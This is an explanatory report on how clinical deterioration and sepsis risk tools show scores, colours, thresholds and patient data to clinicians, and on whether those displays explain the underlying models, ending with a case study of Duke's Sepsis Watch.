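# Patient risk displays in clinical decision support: what they explain and what they leave out

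## What is a clinical risk tool, and what could explaining it mean?

A clinical risk tool estimates how likely a patient is to have a particular outcome, such as sepsis, a surgical complication, a transfer to intensive care or death, within a set period. A few of these tools are still paper charts, but most now run inside the electronic health record, the hospital's database of each patient's observations, test results, diagnoses and orders. They are a type of clinical decision support, which *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues) defines as computerised systems that give health practitioners evidence-based suggestions, alerts and reminders.

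Hospitals use clinical risk tools to help staff on busy wards notice when patients are getting worse. Patients who go on to intensive care or die in hospital often have worsening vital signs about 24 hours beforehand, which staff sometimes overlook, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, a 2026 study of hospital records. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 5% of inpatients deteriorate, and that delays in stepping up their care are common and associated with higher mortality and longer stays.

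### From the health record to the screen

Our example is an invented patient, a woman of 71 on the second day after bowel surgery. At two in the afternoon a nurse measures her breathing rate (22 a minute), oxygen saturation (95%, without extra oxygen), systolic blood pressure (108), pulse (104) and temperature (38.3 °C), and notes that she is alert. The laboratory has just reported a blood lactate of 2.9 mmol/L (above 2 is raised). All of this goes into her record with a time attached.

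The risk tool reads the record at set intervals, or whenever a new value arrives, and picks out its inputs. An input is any piece of patient data the model uses, such as a measurement, a diagnosis, or the fact that a doctor ordered a lactate test, whatever the result. The model is the rule that turns the inputs into a risk score, a number for how likely the patient is to have a stated outcome within a stated time. The software then compares the score with one or more thresholds and puts the patient in a risk band, such as low, medium or high. Ward staff usually see the band, as a colour on a patient list or an alert on a phone, with the number beside it or one click away.

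The thresholds reflect a clinical judgement that the colour does not show. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend more extensive surgery once the estimate reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every necessary one. However, clinicians from different countries favoured thresholds from 5% to 40%. A woman with an estimate of 20% is therefore at high risk by one clinician's threshold and at low risk by another's.

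Some risk scores are not probabilities. On eCART, a tool that predicts deterioration on general wards, a score of 97 does not mean a 97% risk. The tool's high band begins at 97, and when Edelson and colleagues tested it in seven hospitals, 23.3% of the scores in that band preceded a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

### A score that a nurse can add up, and one that nobody can

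The simplest tools add up points. Most hospitals in the National Health Service use NEWS2, the current version of the National Early Warning Score, published by the Royal College of Physicians (2017), a British professional body. A nurse gives each of six vital signs between 0 and 3 points, with more for values further from the healthy range, adds 2 if the patient is on oxygen, and sums the points. The invented patient gets 2 points for her breathing rate and 1 each for oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse and temperature, for a total of 6.

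A total of 5 or 6 falls in the medium band, and 7 or more is high. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) calls for observations at least hourly and an urgent assessment when the total is 5 or more. Many hospitals now calculate the total by computer, but anyone on the ward can redo the sum and see why this patient's score came to 6. If her breathing slowed to 20 breaths a minute, she would lose two points and drop into the low band.

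That short calculation is a complete model explanation, meaning an account of how the model turned this patient's inputs into this risk score. It does not justify the points themselves, which the College's working group set using an analysis of a large hospital database, the ranges in older scores and its members' clinical opinion. NEWS2 does not use laboratory results, so her lactate does not affect the total. It also omits age and frailty and has a reputation for false alarms, which is part of the case for larger models.

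Suppose the hospital instead runs a recurrent neural network, a type of model that reads a record in time order. Every hour it takes in a list of perhaps 300 values, x, and combines them with h, a list of numbers that acts as its running summary of the hours before:

h(now) = f(W·x + U·h(before) + b)

risk score = σ(v·h(now) + c)

W, U and v are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. The developers fit all of these to the records of past patients. The function f is nonlinear, so doubling an input need not double its effect, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. With a summary of 100 numbers, W alone contains 30,000 weights. An engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to tell the nurse why this patient scored 0.34. A lactate of 2.9 does not add a fixed number of points, because its effect depends on the other 299 values and on what the summary carries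 forward from earlier hours.

Sepsis Watch, which Duke University built with deep learning, is a tool of this kind. Panigutti and colleagues worked with another model that reads sequences, the diagnosis codes from a patient's hospital visits over many years. Logistic regression and gradient-boosted models such as eCART fall between these and NEWS2. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum through σ, while gradient-boosted models add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

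### How well a tool works

Studies of these tools often use three measures, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another. In the table below, two invented tools sort the same 1,000 patients into the same three bands. They differ only in the risk they assign to each band.

| Risk band | Patients | Patients who deteriorated | Observed rate | Risk stated by tool A | Risk stated by tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
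| Low | 800 | 8 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Medium | 150 | 15 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| High | 50 | 20 | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Calibration is how closely the stated risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome. Tool A is perfectly calibrated, but Tool B doubles every risk, so a doctor who repeated its 80% to a patient's family would be misleading them.

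Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. If the ward responds only to the high band, this value is 20 out of 50, or 40%, for both tools. If the ward also responds to the medium band, the value falls to 35 out of 200, or 17.5%, but staff reach 35 of the 43 patients who deteriorate instead of 20.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Pairing each of the 43 patients who deteriorated with each of the 957 who did not gives 41,151 pairs. The patient who deteriorated is in the higher band in 30,420 of them, and the two share a band in 8,961, which count as half. The AUROC is about 0.85, again for both tools, because doubling every stated risk does not change the order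 of the patients. Van Calster and colleagues show the same effect with ADNEX. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would mean that nobody qualified for extensive surgery, but its AUROC would stay exactly the same.

Real tools look worse on positive predictive value than their AUROCs would lead a newcomer to expect, mainly because deterioration is rare. Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays, 4.6% of which involved a death on the ward or a transfer from ward to intensive care. eCART had the best AUROC, 0.895. Yet at a threshold chosen to catch about half of the deteriorations, only 17.3% of its flags were right. The original NEWS reached an AUROC of 0.829 and a positive predictive value of 9.5%. The Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary AI score and the most widely available of the group, managed 0.808 and 6.3%, so a score that a nurse can work out on paper beat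 it on both counts. (The paper's affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCART. That is a reason for some caution about first place, though hardly about the order of the others.)

These figures depend on where the tool is used. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports a positive predictive value of 14.2% in its validation data at the same threshold of 97, compared with 23.3% in the seven hospitals that Edelson and colleagues studied. The difference may be partly due to how each study sampled its scores, as well as to the patients, but a hospital that bought the tool because of the higher figure could get a lower value than it expected.

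### The patient, the model and the evidence

A clinician who sees a red band beside the invented patient's name and asks "why?" may want to know any of three things. The first is what is wrong with her, including which results are abnormal and which way they are moving. The second is why the model produced this number. The third is why anyone should believe it, which depends on how well calibrated the tool is, how often its flags are right, and whether its developers tested it on patients like her. A screen can show the full answer to one of these questions and nothing about the other two.

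A patient risk profile displays a patient's risk together with facts about that patient, such as abnormal results, trends and diagnoses. It explains the patient. Research papers tend to blur this by using "data-centric" for different kinds of display. In *EXMOS* (2024), the *data-centric* dashboard describes the training data, including its quality and biases, so it concerns the evidence. The study compares it with a *model-centric* dashboard, which shows influential inputs and decision rules. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya and Stiglic, 2023) uses "data-centric" mostly for a kind of patient risk profile, which compares one patient's values with recommended ranges and other patients "without focusing on what the model considered important".

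Their study also shows how readily people mistake such a profile for an account of the model. The researchers showed eleven health professionals, most with a nursing background, a prototype dashboard that combined panels of patient data with a separate panel of the inputs that most influenced the model. They asked why the system was showing a high risk of diabetes. All eleven pointed to values above the recommended range and to the colour red. Three used only the panels of patient data. The researchers marked every answer as correct, and perhaps most were, since the model was a logistic regression whose inputs included blood glucose and waist size. But nobody could have known from the patient data alone whether an answer was correct.

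The mistake is easy to make because the abnormal values sit next to the risk score, and in this dashboard the same red marked both the high band and the out-of-range results. Clinicians also know from training that high blood glucose means a risk of diabetes, so they already have a plausible explanation for the score without knowing how the model produced it. Sometimes the profile does explain the score. The NEWS2 chart colours each vital sign according to the points it adds, so a nurse can see from the colours how each one contributed to the total.

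Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, provide terms for what goes wrong in the other cases. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and that people cannot detect the problem by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights sensible-looking words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, but the highlighting would not reveal how the system reached its answers.

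One test of whether a display explains a model does not depend on anyone's impression. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper about language models, restates a principle from 2018: a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. If the neural network had random weights, the invented patient's risk score would be worthless, but her profile would still show a lactate of 2.9 in red and a rising pulse. The profile therefore does not explain the model, although it describes her accurately. The NEWS2 chart passes the test because scrambling its points would also change its colours.

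Jacovi and Goldberg would add that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that no explanation simpler than the model will match it everywhere. A profile is more faithful when its red values are the ones that moved the score than when the model never used them. Telling these two kinds of profile apart requires studying the model itself, and even then, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, researchers have only indirect measures of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions.

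### The method and the interface

Describing the model involves two separate tasks, generating an explanation and presenting it to a user. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, trace this division to DARPA, the American defence research agency. One method for generating an explanation is Shapley values, which divide the credit for a single risk score among the inputs. The interface is the bar chart, sentence or coloured list that a clinician sees. *X-SYS* (2026) similarly separates how people experience explanations from how engineers produce them.

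A risk display that is easier to read can leave out factors the model uses. Before building their dashboard, Bhattacharya and Stiglic showed four health workers an existing display of Shapley values, and the group found it too complex. The team kept the method but redrew the display as short red and green bars with percentages, and included only factors a patient can change, such as weight and physical activity. The model's data included age, but the new panel had no bar for it, so a reader could not learn how much age contributed to a patient's risk score. Leaving age out makes sense for advising patients, but it makes the explanation of the model less complete. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines completeness as how accurately an interface describes the model's overall workings, and the missing bar would lower the display's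 completeness by that definition.

A patient risk profile fits this scheme awkwardly because it can have an interface but no generating method. The software fetches the latest results, compares them with reference ranges and colours them in, all without using the model. The profile may look the same to a clinician as a panel of Shapley values. The term "interface-level explanation" is useful here because it covers anything the screen offers to help a user make sense of a risk score, whether or not it describes the model.

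## What do these tools show clinicians beside the risk score?

These tools usually show a risk score with other information, such as a colour, a place in a ranked list, a trend line, a table of recent results, a list of risk factors, a comparison with other people, an uncertainty range or the histories of similar past patients.

One way to sort these display elements is to imagine that the hospital replaced its model with another that gave the invented patient on the surgical ward the same score. As with the random weights earlier, an element that stayed the same could not explain the score, but one that changed might still reveal very little about how the model works.

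| Element | Question it answers | Where its content comes from | Would it change with the new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour band | Is the risk high enough to act on? | The score and the thresholds | No, if the thresholds stay put |
| Ranked patient list | Whom should I see first? | Every patient's score | Her place might, because other patients' scores would |
| Trend line | Is she getting better or worse? | Past scores or past measurements | Past scores would; measurements would not |
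| Table of recent results | What is abnormal now? | The health record | No |
| List of risk factors | What puts her at risk? | Medical knowledge and the record, or the model | Only if the software works it out from the model |
| Comparison with a population | Is this unusual? | Reference ranges, or other patients' outcomes or scores | Only if it uses other patients' scores |
| Uncertainty range | How far off might the score be? | The model and the gaps in her data | Usually |
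| Similar past patients | What happened to people like her? | Old records and a rule for similarity | Only if the model uses that rule to predict |

### Colour, rank and trend

The Epic Deterioration Index, which did worse than a paper score in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, runs inside the record system that Epic sells to hospitals. Every 15 minutes it recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each inpatient. In *Epic Deterioration Index Replacing Rothman for Early Detection of At-Risk Patients*, the Texas hospital group Houston Methodist tells its doctors that the number appears in colour on the summary report and on display boards. Doctors can also add it as a column to their own patient lists, according to the group's tip sheet, *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021).

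The colour depends only on the score and the thresholds, so it adds no information about the model beyond the score. Red also does not always mean high risk. On the Rothman Index trend graph, red dots mark time in intensive care, blue dots intermediate care, black dots an ordinary ward and tan dots the emergency department, according to the help page *RI Data Points*. A nurse used to traffic-light bands could easily mistake a run of red dots for a run of dangerous scores.

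A ranked list helps staff who look after many patients at once. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (2016) describes how two Californian hospitals in the Kaiser Permanente group added three scores to the patient list. The first measures how unstable the patient has been over the past 72 hours, the second measures the burden of illness over the past 12 months, and the third estimates the risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours. Rapid response nurses, who go to patients in trouble on any ward, had been searching through vital signs and laboratory results by hand, and began sorting the list by the scores instead. The 12-hour risk is calculated from the other two scores and further variables, so a nurse can see two of its inputs but not how much each counts.

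A trend line appeals to clinicians because they already think about whether a patient is getting better or worse. A nurse interviewed by UNC Health (2022), a hospital group in North Carolina, uses the Epic index to see which way a patient's health is heading and "why it might be deteriorating". She is asking about the patient, and past measurements can help answer her question regardless of how the model uses them.

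The line can look more up to date than it is. The index uses the latest recorded values, but a surgeon quoted in *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (Barry, Purdue and colleagues, 2026) noted that nurses may record vital signs only every few hours. The software may therefore recalculate the score a dozen times from the same pulse reading. A flat line can mean that the patient is stable, or that nobody has taken a measurement for hours. Showing the time beside each result would let staff tell the difference.

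### Recent results and risk factors

*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes SepsisLab, a prototype that shows the patient's history, recent laboratory results and vital signs in the middle of the screen and the model's predictions in a separate panel on the right.

When space is short, someone must choose which results to list. A list ordered by abnormality might start with the invented patient's lactate of 2.9 and her temperature of 38.3 °C. A list of the factors that raised her score most might start with her age, which no reference range would mark as abnormal. Both lists would be accurate, but without a heading a nurse could not tell which kind she was reading.

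Lists of risk factors have the same ambiguity. Houston Methodist's tip sheet says doctors will see the index's "contributing factors" but doesn't explain how the software picks them. Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025), which describes how the company manages the risks of its predictive tools, refers to visual aids, cues and notification text that help users understand "the factors considered". Pulse, for example, could be considered for every patient on the ward but have little effect on one patient's score.

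HeartScore, the European Society of Cardiology's website for estimating a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, bases its chart of risk factors on its risk model, so a different model would produce a different chart. *Petal-X* (Rojo, Lamqaddam and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with a pie chart of how much each modifiable factor contributes to the risk, and a second display of how far the risk would fall if the patient met particular treatment goals.

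Like Bhattacharya and Stiglic's diabetes dashboard, the pie chart leaves out age. In Rojo and colleagues' simplified version of SCORE2, the society's current formula, going from age 45 to 70 adds 8.7 percentage points to a man's ten-year risk, compared with 5.8 for a rise in blood pressure from 100 to 180 and 3.7 for smoking. The chart would not show a 68-year-old man that his age accounts for more of his risk than any of the slices.

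### Other people as a yardstick

The HeRO monitor, which hospitals use for premature babies, shows the baby's risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours as a multiple of the usual risk. The score runs from 0 to 7, and a 2 means double the usual risk. The software calculates it every hour from the heartbeat alone. According to *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*, the inputs are how little the heart rate varies, how often it briefly slows, and how irregular it is.

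Staff could hardly get the HeRO score's warning from the ordinary monitor. In the hours before a diagnosis of sepsis, the average heart rate rose only from 159 to 160 beats a minute, while the score rose visibly. A table of recent results would have been accurate but useless. In a randomised trial of 3,003 very small premature babies in nine units, displaying the score cut deaths associated with sepsis from 20% to 12%. *Stratified Management for Bacterial Infections in Late Preterm and Term Neonates* reports that overall deaths fell from 10.2% to 8.1%, but that more tests for sepsis were done.

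A multiple is hard to use without knowing the risk it multiplies. Doubling takes a 1% risk to 2%, but a 5% risk to 10%. *Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis* reports that how often the index is right depends strongly on how premature the baby is. A hospital in Rotterdam partly gets around this problem by comparing each baby's index with that baby's own baseline. Its guideline, described in *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening*, says doctors should consider blood tests for inflammation when the index rises more than 2 points above that baseline.

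Past patients can serve as the yardstick too. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction*, built a prototype for people in Singapore with diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol. It predicts complications within five years. The software puts each of 69 variables on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight w that three clinicians agreed on, and computes the distance between the new patient, A, and each past patient, B:

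distance(A, B) = √ Σ (w·a − w·b)²

It then takes the ten nearest patients and counts how many had a complication. If four did, the stated risk is 40%, and the doctor can open any of the ten records to see what happened. Here the display shows the model's actual calculation, so a doctor who understands the display understands where the number came from.

The method has drawbacks. With ten neighbours, the risk can only be a multiple of 10%. The AUROC was 0.718, a little better than logistic regression but below the 0.766 of the best model on the same data. Years with diabetes have a weight of 10 and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood glucose, has a weight of 5, but because of the squaring, a difference of the same size on the scale counts four times as much for years with diabetes, not twice as much. HbA1c was missing for 77% of the patients, many of whom did not have diabetes. The software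 gave them all a normal value, so some of the similarity between patients is based on assumed results.

A designer could show the same ten patients beside a neural network's score. Those patients would then form a patient risk profile made up of other people, and they would be the same whichever network produced the score.

### Showing uncertainty: the HEART interface

An uncertainty range usually depends on the model, because another model could give the invented patient the same score with a wider or narrower range. SepsisLab draws the range as a grey area around the risk line. Its designers knew that people read other formats more accurately, but they cared more about showing relative risk than exact values. Beside the line, a bar chart ranks the laboratory tests that would narrow the range most, so a doctor can see which ones to consider ordering.

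The most detailed example is HEART, an interface for intensive care after heart surgery. Nourani, Nguyen and colleagues developed it with clinicians over 16 months (*The HEART Interface*, 2026). Its underlying model, as planned in *Predictive Analytics in Cardiothoracic Care* (Mazhude, Kramer and colleagues, 2024), uses more than 200 variables per patient to predict 11 outcomes, including stroke, kidney injury and death. Showing all 11 scores for every bed would overwhelm staff, so the designers split the display in two.

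The view of the whole unit labels risks by colour: red for high, orange for moderate-high, yellow for moderate and light blue for minimal. It normally hides minimal risks, but shows one if the uncertainty is wide enough that the risk might be moderate. If a patient has only minimal risks, the view displays a label saying that the system predicts no adverse events, so that staff do not have to interpret a blank space.

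The single-patient view shows each outcome as a horizontal bar with a percentage. A dot marks the estimate, and a line through it shows the confidence interval. If the interval crosses into another coloured band, the bar gets a dashed border. The border identifies borderline cases, which would look as certain as any other if the display used only coloured bands.

Much of the reasoning behind HEART's design comes from fieldwork by Barry and colleagues, who spent three days in a heart-surgery unit in November 2023 and interviewed 14 staff. Staff already called alarms "red", "yellow" and "blue" after the colours on the bedside monitors, so HEART's light blue for minimal risk fits that habit better than green would. Staff also worried about predictions built on missing or late data, and missing data is the main source of the uncertainty that HEART displays. Nourani and colleagues also tested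 the design in an expert walkthrough, where specialists worked through the screens. Barry and colleagues write that formal acceptance testing in the unit has not yet been done, so there is no evidence yet about HEART's effect on decisions or patients.

Uncertainty displays can also cause problems. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed health staff forecasts with 95% prediction intervals. Many misread the intervals, and the staff became less confident in their decisions.

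### One patient, several thresholds

Suppose the invented patient scores 62 on the Epic index. RWJBarnabas Health, a group of 12 hospitals in New Jersey, told Becker's Hospital Review that its system shows scores of 0 to 30 in green, 31 to 59 in yellow and 60 or more in red. Her score would be red there, and the software would text the rapid response team with the main reason for the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* gives the threshold at Stanford Hospital as 65, so nobody there would get a message, even though her chance of deteriorating is the same under both rules.

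If her score rose to 66 an hour later, the Stanford software would alert her nurse and doctor, with instructions to hold a structured discussion about her. Under the RWJBarnabas rule, her colour would stay red.

The two hospitals' disagreement is not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists studies of the same index that used thresholds of 41, 54, 60 and 69. In the hospitals that Edelson and colleagues studied, raising the threshold from 41 to 54 increased the share of flags that were correct from 6% to 14%, but reduced the share of deteriorating patients that the index caught from 50% to 24%.

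The choice of alert threshold depends on how many false alarms a team can handle. Stanford chose a threshold of 65 because about 20% of alerts were then correct and the alerts caught about 20% of events. RWJBarnabas adjusted its bands after finding the alerts too sensitive. The Kaiser hospitals set their threshold at a 12-hour risk of 8%, which meant assessing 10 to 12 patients for each one who deteriorated. Their clinicians considered that workload acceptable, although the alerts caught only a quarter of the deteriorations.

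Rounding has similar effects. The printed SCORE2 charts group age into steps of five years and systolic blood pressure into steps of 20, and colour each cell on a scale that varies with age. A man who lowers his blood pressure from 158 to 141 stays in the same cell, so the chart shows no benefit. If it falls two more points, he moves into the next cell and his charted risk drops. But the charts rank patients in nearly the same order as the full formula (a correlation of about 0.95), so the rounding is a reasonable compromise for a tool that doctors can use without a computer.

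Exact figures can also confuse people. *Technology Acceptance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Predicting Delirium* describes a tool that first showed percentages, which clinicians found hard to interpret. The developers switched to a bar with three bands and an arrow marking the patient's position. One user liked being able to spot patients close to the next band.

### Waiting to be read, or interrupting

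Clinicians see a score in a column only when they look at it, but an alert interrupts them, and intensive care staff already get more interruptions than they can deal with. All 14 people Barry and colleagues interviewed brought up alarm fatigue, the habit of ignoring alarms because so many are false. Those who named a threshold for alerts wanted the model's confidence to be at least 75%.

For some outcomes, an alert threshold of 75% would effectively switch the alerts off. Mazhude and colleagues put the rate of stroke after heart surgery at between 0.8% and 5.2%, depending on the operation. A well-calibrated model would seldom give any patient a 75% risk of stroke, so an alert set there would miss most strokes. A display can show a 35% risk without sounding an alarm. Barry and colleagues suggest visual signals for predictions made hours ahead, but doubt that staff will notice a number changing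 silently on a screen when the danger is serious and close.

Hospitals can also choose which staff the alerts interrupt. RWJBarnabas sends its red alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse. At the Kaiser hospitals, the team checks the scores every six hours and puts alerts behind cardiac arrests and ordinary emergency calls, because an alert concerns the next 12 hours.

### Why developers show the patient and leave out the model

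Time is the most obvious reason. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the plan for a study of the Epic index, describes teams of doctors who look after 12 patients on average and up to 20, walk between wards for most of the day and read records on mobile devices. The nurses stay on one ward and work at a computer on wheels. The planners chose how to deliver the predictions to suit these habits. A phone screen has room for a score and a reason, and a doctor walking between patients may not want more.

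Record systems further limit the choice of display. They already provide columns, coloured numbers and reports, but developers have to build and connect a new kind of chart. Fang and colleagues' tool ran outside the record, so users had to type in the patient's details themselves, which is workable in a demonstration but hard to imagine on a busy ward.

Recent results also let staff check the inputs, which a table of weights does not. A nurse told Barry and colleagues that a patient brushing their teeth can set off an alarm for a dangerous heart rhythm. Someone who sees the invented patient's pulse of 104 beside her score can take it again.

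A hospital that buys a proprietary score can choose the colours, the thresholds and the results to list beside it, but it cannot display weights that it has never seen. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that Epic has not publicly shared the details of its index's structure, parameters or training. The Stanford researchers identify the index as an ordinal logistic regression, a relatively simple kind of model, with 31 inputs. Houston Methodist's tip sheet gives 16, perhaps because of a different version or a different way of counting. Even when a model is published, clinicians may not see how it works. The SCORE2 formula is public, but Rojo and colleagues point out that websites which give only the resulting risk still turn it into a black box.

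## How did Sepsis Watch work without explaining its model, and was that defensible?

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch in its emergency department on 5 November 2018. The tool calculated risk scores with a recurrent neural network, and its developers told staff that it would give no reasons for them. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) presents the developers' history of the project and their argument that the tool did not have to explain its scores. Members of the same group later interviewed the nurses and doctors who used the tool, so the case offers a rare view of what staff do with a score and some facts about the patient but no model explanation.

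### From the health record to a phone call

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can cause organ failure and death, and no single test confirms it. Duke had already tried automatic pop-up warnings based on the National Early Warning Score, the forerunner of NEWS2. They appeared more than 100 times a day in some patients' records, and staff cancelled 86% of all the pop-ups. Clinicians also told the team that most failures in treating sepsis happened after somebody had recognised it, when a follow-up step was missed or delayed. American hospitals must report how often they complete SEP-1, a federally defined set of steps that includes antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures (samples grown in a laboratory to find bacteria) within three hours. The team therefore built a tool to find patients and track their treatment.

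The developers trained the network on about 42,000 hospital stays containing 32 million data points. Every hour it takes in a patient's age, earlier diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines, and estimates the risk that the patient will meet Duke's criteria for sepsis within four hours. Its inputs also include clinicians' actions, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that recording whether such actions had taken place improved the model's performance.

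The nurse on duty saw the results on a tablet, with a coloured card for each patient in the emergency department.

| Card | Meaning | What set the colour | Did the nurse have to phone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Meets the criteria for sepsis | Fixed criteria, checked every five minutes | Yes |
| Red | High risk | The network's hourly score, above 60% | Yes |
| Orange | Medium risk | The network's hourly score | No |
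| Yellow | Low risk | The network's hourly score | No |

The black cards came from a list of criteria that clinicians had agreed on, not from the network, so anyone with the list could have explained why a card was black. Before the launch, the team counted about 14 patients a day who met the criteria and about seven at high risk. If those numbers held after the launch, around two-thirds of the phone calls began with a rule that staff could look up, and the rest with a score that nobody could explain.

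The nurse was on the rapid response team and worked elsewhere in the hospital. For each black or red card, the nurse phoned the senior emergency physician, who alone could diagnose sepsis. If the physician agreed that the patient needed treatment, the nurse moved the card to another page of the app and tracked the three-hour and six-hour steps until staff had completed them. The physicians did not see the screen. Over the phone, they got a risk category and whatever the nurse had found in the patient's record.

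### What a red card meant

At the red threshold, the positive predictive value was 20%, so of seven red cards a day, one or two would be right and five or six would be false alarms. The team had set the threshold with the nurse's workload in mind, and agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders then checked the threshold by reviewing 50 high-risk cases.

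If a score of 60% meant a 60% risk of sepsis, at least 60% of the patients above the threshold would have developed it, but only 20% did. Unless the team counted cases over a different period from the one the model predicts, the score overstated the risk at least threefold. This did little harm as long as nurses acted on the colour, but a nurse who told a physician that a patient had "a 65% chance of sepsis" would have been badly wrong. The colours hid the poor calibration from users, and may also have kept them from being misled by it.

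The screen also showed facts about the patient, including lactate and white blood cell count, and accounts differ on how the software chose them. According to Sendak and Futoma's team, clinicians specified the information that would accompany the risk level. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), an anthropologist's study of the project before its launch, describes a display of readings that the model had marked as unusual. Under the first account, the display would be a patient risk profile, and under the second, it would be closer to a model explanation. The first account seems more likely, because the developers write that they made no deliberate effort to explain the network's output.

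### The model facts sheet

The team put what it did know about the model on a one-page model facts sheet, laid out like a prescription drug label. The sheet covers the model's purpose, the data behind it, its test results, suitable and unsuitable uses, and when to stop using it. According to the warnings, nobody had tested the model on patients in intensive care, and the developers had trained it to find only the first episode of sepsis in a hospital stay. The warnings also state that the model "is not interpretable" and gives no rationale for high risk scores. Clinicians are to weigh the score against everything else they know about the patient.

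The sheet discloses more than most of the displays described so far, several of which don't make clear whether the listed factors came from the model. But its performance figures are AUROCs, which measure how well the model ranks patients: 0.882 on held-out records from 2014 and 2015, and 0.943 on emergency visits from 2018. A nurse deciding how hard to press a busy physician needs the positive predictive value. Someone who read 0.943 as "right 94% of the time" would wrongly expect most red cards to be correct.

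### What nurses and physicians did without an explanation

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019, a few months after the launch. Four of the 15 had helped design the tool, and some of its developers co-wrote the study, which probably made the answers more favorable.

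The nurses liked the display, found its colours and pages easy to use, and thought the tool more accurate than the warning scores they had used before. The physicians trusted it less. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them, and said many of the false alarms were for conditions such as flare-ups of chronic lung disease.

Before phoning, nurses opened the patient's full record and read the notes, results and medicines. The designers had not planned this step. Nurses added it because physicians asked questions and they wanted to show that they had prepared. One nurse said that in a typical call she would mention that the patient had come in with a cough and had already been given a lactate test and antibiotics, then ask whether the physician was thinking of sepsis. In effect, the nurse was compiling a patient risk profile by hand and reading it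 to the physician.

This gave the physician reasons to suspect sepsis, but not necessarily the reasons for the red card. Most people in an emergency department have something in their record that fits an infection, so a nurse who looks for support for a red card will usually find some, whatever moved the score. The nurse's explanation is therefore likely to be plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, whether or not it is faithful. The nurses were clear about the difference. Physicians sometimes asked why a patient who did not look septic was at high risk, and one nurse told the interviewers, "Obviously, I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way".

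The lack of reasons may also have delayed calls. The record contains very little early in a visit, so nurses felt uncomfortable calling about a high-risk patient and sometimes waited for more results. The model performed well in the first hour after arrival, so waiting lost some of the early warning that was its main purpose. A list of the inputs behind the score might have given nurses the confidence to call sooner, but it might equally have shown them that the score rested on very little data.

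To one physician, blood cultures seemed to "weigh very heavily in the algorithm", because ordering them led to a call from Sepsis Watch about an hour later, every time. The physician had ordered the cultures as a precaution and wasn't worried enough to start the full set of sepsis treatments, so the call only repeated a suspicion the physician already had.

The theory could well be right, because the network updates hourly and its inputs include clinicians' actions, so an order could raise the next score. Alternatively, the fixed criteria behind the black cards may count a culture order as a sign of suspected infection, as definitions of sepsis built on electronic records commonly do. The order would then have affected the tool, but not through the network. Or the calls may have come because patients who need cultures are ill in ways that raise the score anyway, and the physician remembered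 the times when order and call coincided. The card could not show which explanation was correct, since a lactate of 2.9 would look the same in all three cases. The developers could have found out by running the network on past records with and without the culture orders and comparing the scores.

### The comparison with laboratory tests

The developers defended Sepsis Watch partly by comparing it to a laboratory test. Most doctors who order a blood test could not explain how the laboratory produces the result. They know how often the test catches the condition and how often it gives a false alarm, and regulators check that laboratories are reliable. On this view, a risk score needs only the same evidence and oversight.

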